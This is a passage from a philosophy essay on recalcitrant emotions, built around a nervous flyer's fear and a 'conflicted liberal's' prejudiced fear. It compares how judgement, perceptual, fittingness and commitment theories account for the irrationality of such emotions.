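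The resentment example is less convincing than the rest. People do say they still resent a decision they now consider fair. D'Arms and Jacobson would redescribe this as anger, but then the prediction depends partly on which word we choose. The argument from Clare's wider behaviour is stronger and doesn't need their theory of two systems.

### The comparison with optical illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them. D'Arms and Jacobson attribute the illusion, like Clare's fear, to a specialised system that works largely independently of what a person believes.

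The comparison suits perceptual theorists particularly well. If fear is a perception of danger, Clare perceives the plane as dangerous while judging it safe, and she no more contradicts herself than someone who has measured the lines and still sees them as unequal. Laasik, drawing on Döring's work, calls this relation "conflict without contradiction". Döring defends the natural conclusion in *Why recalcitrant emotions are not irrational* (2014).

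But nobody thinks you *ought* to stop seeing the lines as unequal, whereas Clare's friends tell her that she shouldn't be afraid, and she agrees. Tappolet counts this among the main objections to the perceptual theory. Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating recalcitrant emotions*, objects that judgement theories make Clare too irrational, while perceptual theories imply that nothing is wrong. Benbaji (2013), in *How is Recalcitrant Emotion Possible?*, thinks the comparison with illusions is misleading. Benbaji's example is Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and now fears Fido, a puppy she knows is harmless.

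Clare's fear is inaccurate, as a perceptual theorist could point out, but that is a different fault from its conflict with her judgement. If, unknown to anyone on board, an engine were about to fail, her fear would be accurate but would conflict with her judgement as much as before. And a passenger who wrongly believes that the plane is unsafe has an inaccurate fear without any conflict. Grzankowski (2023) describes the conflict as a kind of inconsistency that puts pressure on a person, which she could relieve by revising either attitude.

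A better reply is that people can partly control their emotions, whereas no amount of practice makes the lines look equal. D'Arms and Jacobson use a similar idea to explain why it makes sense to criticise fear. Because emotions move us to act and we have some control over them, we need to decide which ones to endorse. So we put the emotion's evaluation into words, such as "this is dangerous", and ask whether it is correct. On this view, danger is a standard we apply to fear, and fear need not include the thought that something is dangerous.

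As Silva also held, only danger counts in favour of fear. Whether fear *fits* a growling dog can therefore depend on the fact that the dog is a pug, but not on the usefulness of staying calm. Knowing it's a pug is also more likely to calm you down than knowing that calm would be useful.

This explains why we can sensibly tell Clare that there is nothing to be afraid of. It doesn't quite show that she is irrational when telling her doesn't help, since she has limited control over her fear.

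### Whether Clare is irrational if she stays in her seat

Michael Brady looks for a fault in recalcitrant emotions that is less serious than self-contradiction but absent from illusions. In *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions* (2009), he argues that these emotions incline people to accept an evaluation they have already rejected. Clare listens for changes in the engine noise and gets ready to escape, which inclines her to think that she is in danger. Her vigilance also uses up attention and energy for no purpose, whereas insuring a house that you believe won't burn down gives you financial security. Brady adds that a scientist may study the Müller-Lyer lines closely but does so by choice, while Clare can't keep her mind off the engines.

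Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, doubts that an inclination alone makes someone irrational. If you briefly feel inclined to put your hand in a campfire, you are not irrational unless you do it. Clare boards the plane and tries to read, which seems to deserve praise.

A brief impulse at a campfire is quite different from hours of unwanted vigilance, so this objection is weaker against Brady's point about waste than against his point about inclination. But Clare doesn't choose to focus on the engines. Someone who can't concentrate because of the neighbours' music also wastes attention, and we would call him unlucky rather than irrational.

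Döring (2015), in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?*, takes rationality to require coherence and argues that merely having a recalcitrant emotion is not incoherent. Clare becomes incoherent only if she lets her fear influence what she concludes or does. Döring thinks it would even be counterproductive to require people's emotions and judgements always to agree. Huck's case suggests why, since he would have met that requirement by losing his sympathy for Jim.

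Armitage illustrates Döring's view with a passenger who takes a longer and more expensive train journey instead of flying, while still believing that he should fly. Like Emily, he acts akratically. But Clare might decide that avoiding six hours of terror is worth the extra fare. She would then take the train because of her fear without being akratic. She would be treating her fear as a fact about herself, like a bad back, and wouldn't need to believe that the plane is dangerous.

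Armitage agrees with Döring that fear can make Clare's reasoning irrational, but he thinks this need not involve a second, contradictory judgement. To plan how she would reach the emergency exit, Clare only has to *accept* that there is a danger, not judge that the plane will crash. Accepting something, in Armitage's sense, means treating it as true for the purpose of deciding what to do. It can be sensible to accept something you don't believe, as when a lawyer defends a client she thinks is guilty. The lawyer has a professional reason to do so, but Armitage thinks Clare has no reason of any kind to accept that there is a danger, because she believes there is none to escape. She is like someone who carries an umbrella in Hong Kong on a sunny autumn day when every forecast is dry.

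This is a good account of how fear can affect someone's thinking without changing her beliefs. It applies best to a passenger who is convinced she is *completely* safe, as Armitage's passenger is. Most nervous passengers probably believe only that the risk is tiny. Airline crews ask everyone to find the nearest exit, and a calm passenger can do so because a crash is possible. Clare's planning becomes irrational when it goes far beyond what such a small risk justifies, for instance if she rehearses her escape for the whole flight to Lisbon.

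### Helm's conflicting commitments

Helm thinks Clare is irrational even if her fear doesn't influence her reasoning or actions. On his theory, emotions and evaluative judgements are both commitments that together make up a single view of what matters. In *Emotions and Motivation*, he says that a conflict between them is irrational and that the person ought to resolve it. Clare should either rethink her judgement or, if she is convinced it is correct, bring her fear under control.

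Helm allows that the judgement, rather than the emotion, may be at fault. He imagines walking down an unfamiliar street late at night, feeling afraid while telling himself that he is perfectly safe. The fear may persist because the judgement is wishful thinking, in which case he ought to give up or at least suspend the judgement. Helm also accepts that people can be afraid of something without having judged it to be dangerous, because he thinks emotions need less support than judgements do. Clare, by contrast, has a conflict because she has judged that the plane is safe.

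This explains how recalcitrant emotions differ from illusions, since seeing two lines as unequal doesn't commit anyone to the claim that they are. *In defense of the argument for emotional assent* (Dunkley Smith, 2018) defends the closely related argument that we can explain the irrationality of recalcitrant emotions only if emotions involve a kind of assent that is not judgement.

This may make Clare as irrational as the judgement theory did, because she seems to assent to the danger in feeling fear while denying it in her judgement. Helm can reply that the fear comes over her passively, whereas she makes the judgement actively, so only the judgement is her considered opinion. That makes the conflict less serious than a contradiction between two judgements, but stressing that the fear merely happens to her also makes it look less like assent.

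Brady raises a further problem. According to Helm, Clare's fear commits her to being relieved when the plane lands. But her judgement implies that she has escaped no danger, so if she is relieved, she has two recalcitrant emotions instead of one. Helm's best reply is that the fear commits her to relief only other things being equal, and here they are not, because she ought to give up the fear.

That reply requires a way of deciding which commitment Clare should give up. Her fear and her judgement both reflect the importance of her safety, which is the focus of the fear. They conflict only over whether the plane threatens her safety, which depends on the plane's condition. She should revise the judgement if the engine is about to fail and try to lose the fear if the plane is sound. So Helm needs the same standard of accuracy that tracking theorists use.

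Helm describes a daughter who has to present her science project to her whole school and is frightened of making a fool of herself. After talking it over, she judges that the presentation is an exciting chance to learn. Helm thinks this judgement ought to change how she feels. She may know exactly how likely she is to stumble over her words and still have to decide how much that matters. Her commitments play a larger part here than in some other conflicts between emotion and judgement, because she is partly deciding what to care about.

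In *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, Majeed doubts that the irrationality of recalcitrant emotions can help us choose a theory of emotion, partly because the term covers at least two phenomena. *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*, a post on the iCog blog, distinguishes an emotion's conflict with a judgement from its persistence against that judgement. For example, a passenger who judges that flying is safe might suddenly feel afraid at take-off, then calm down as soon as he notices the conflict. His fear conflicted with his judgement but did not persist against it.

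The distinction makes some of the theories seem more compatible. Someone could accept that D'Arms and Jacobson's two systems explain why Clare's fear persists and that Helm's commitments explain why she has a conflict to resolve.

### The conflicted liberal

In 2018 Carman discussed a conflicted liberal, who fears people of another race but rejects this fear. Suppose a man of that race is walking towards her on an empty pavement one evening. He is doing nothing unusual and she judges that he is no threat, but she is still afraid and wants to cross the road.

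The man is not dangerous, so his being dangerous can't be a reason to cross. A perceptual theorist would say that her fear misrepresents him, and an attitudinal theorist would say that nothing about him makes her attitude correct. She might still wonder whether she has noticed something she can't put into words, as Helm might have done on the dark street. She could ask whether she would be afraid of a man of her own race walking in the same way. If not, her fear is probably a response to his race and gives her no evidence about him. If he happened to be planning to rob her, her fear would fit and she would have a reason to cross, but her fear would have matched that reason only by luck.

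Greenspan's view implies that the woman has some reason to cross anyway, because crossing would relieve her discomfort. Clare could take the train for the same kind of reason. But if the woman crosses, the man will probably guess why, so she would be relieving her discomfort by insulting him.

A judgement theorist would say that she believes he is dangerous, whatever she tells herself. This is more plausible than it was for Clare, since people often have prejudices that they deny. As in D'Arms and Jacobson's approach to Clare, it helps to look at the rest of the woman's behaviour. If she would also hesitate to rent the man a room or to believe him in court, perhaps she hasn't rejected the prejudice. If she feels the fear only on dark pavements and resists it there, it is fairer to take her at her word.

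Döring thinks the woman is not irrational to be afraid, but would be if she crossed the road against her judgement. Döring also explains why the woman's fear may seem more irrational than Clare's. She thinks an emotion gives this impression when it challenges someone's "agential identity", roughly her sense of who she is as an agent. Clare can shrug and call herself a nervous flyer, but the woman, as a liberal, is trying to be someone who treats people as equals, so her fear is harder for her to live with.

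This accounts for her shame, although a simpler moral explanation may do as well, since her fear, unlike Clare's, is unfair to someone. D'Arms and Jacobson would separate this moral criticism from the question of whether the fear is fitting. The fear is unfitting because the man is harmless, and an innocent origin would not make it any more fitting.

On Brady's account, her fear carries another risk. While she is afraid, she watches the man closely and is inclined to see him as a threat. If he reaches into his pocket for his keys, she may take the movement as confirmation. This matters much more than a minute's wasted attention, because it could lead her to give up a correct judgement. If she starts planning an escape, she is also irrational by Armitage's standard, since she is treating the man as a threat without a reason. She can't say that she is only being careful if she wouldn't take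 the same care with anyone else.

If emotions bring commitments with them, her fear commits her to keeping away from the man for as long as she has it. Her judgement commits her to treating him like any other passer-by. She should walk on, because she ought to give up the fear and its commitment therefore doesn't count in favour of crossing, just as Graham's malice didn't count in favour of another insult.

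As with the miser, coherence alone doesn't determine whether she should change her feelings or her judgement. If she is uneasy around people of that race in many other situations, her judgement is what doesn't fit, and she could become more coherent by embracing the prejudice. She should change her feelings because the people she fears are not dangerous and have done nothing to deserve her suspicion.

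The views give different verdicts on her fear.

| View | What is wrong with the fear | Does it bear on whether to cross? | What would remove the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement theory | It includes a judgement that contradicts another of hers | Yes, because she partly believes that he is dangerous | Giving up the judgement that he is dangerous |
| Döring's perceptual theory | It is inaccurate, but having it is not irrational | Not unless she endorses it | Losing the fear would end the inaccuracy; she avoids irrationality by not reasoning or acting from it |
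| D'Arms and Jacobson | It doesn't fit him | No, because he is not dangerous | Losing the fear |
| Brady | It inclines her to accept what she has rejected | It prepares her to cross but doesn't justify crossing | Ending the vigilance and the inclination |
| Helm | It conflicts with her judgement | It commits her to avoiding him, but she ought to give up that commitment | Bringing the fear into line with the judgement |

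None of these views implies that she can lose the fear immediately by deciding to. Vierkant explains that, for Helm, people can control their motivations through the commitments they make in judgement, and also indirectly. The woman's judgement may be enough to keep her on the pavement tonight, but changing the fear will probably take longer. She might get to know more people of that race, notice when she becomes suspicious and ask what prompted it, and keep walking on when she is afraid. She has reason to work on the fear even when it no longer affects where she walks, because it would lead her to misjudge other people she meets. She would miss this reason if she thought of the fear only as a false alarm, which she could ignore once the man had passed.
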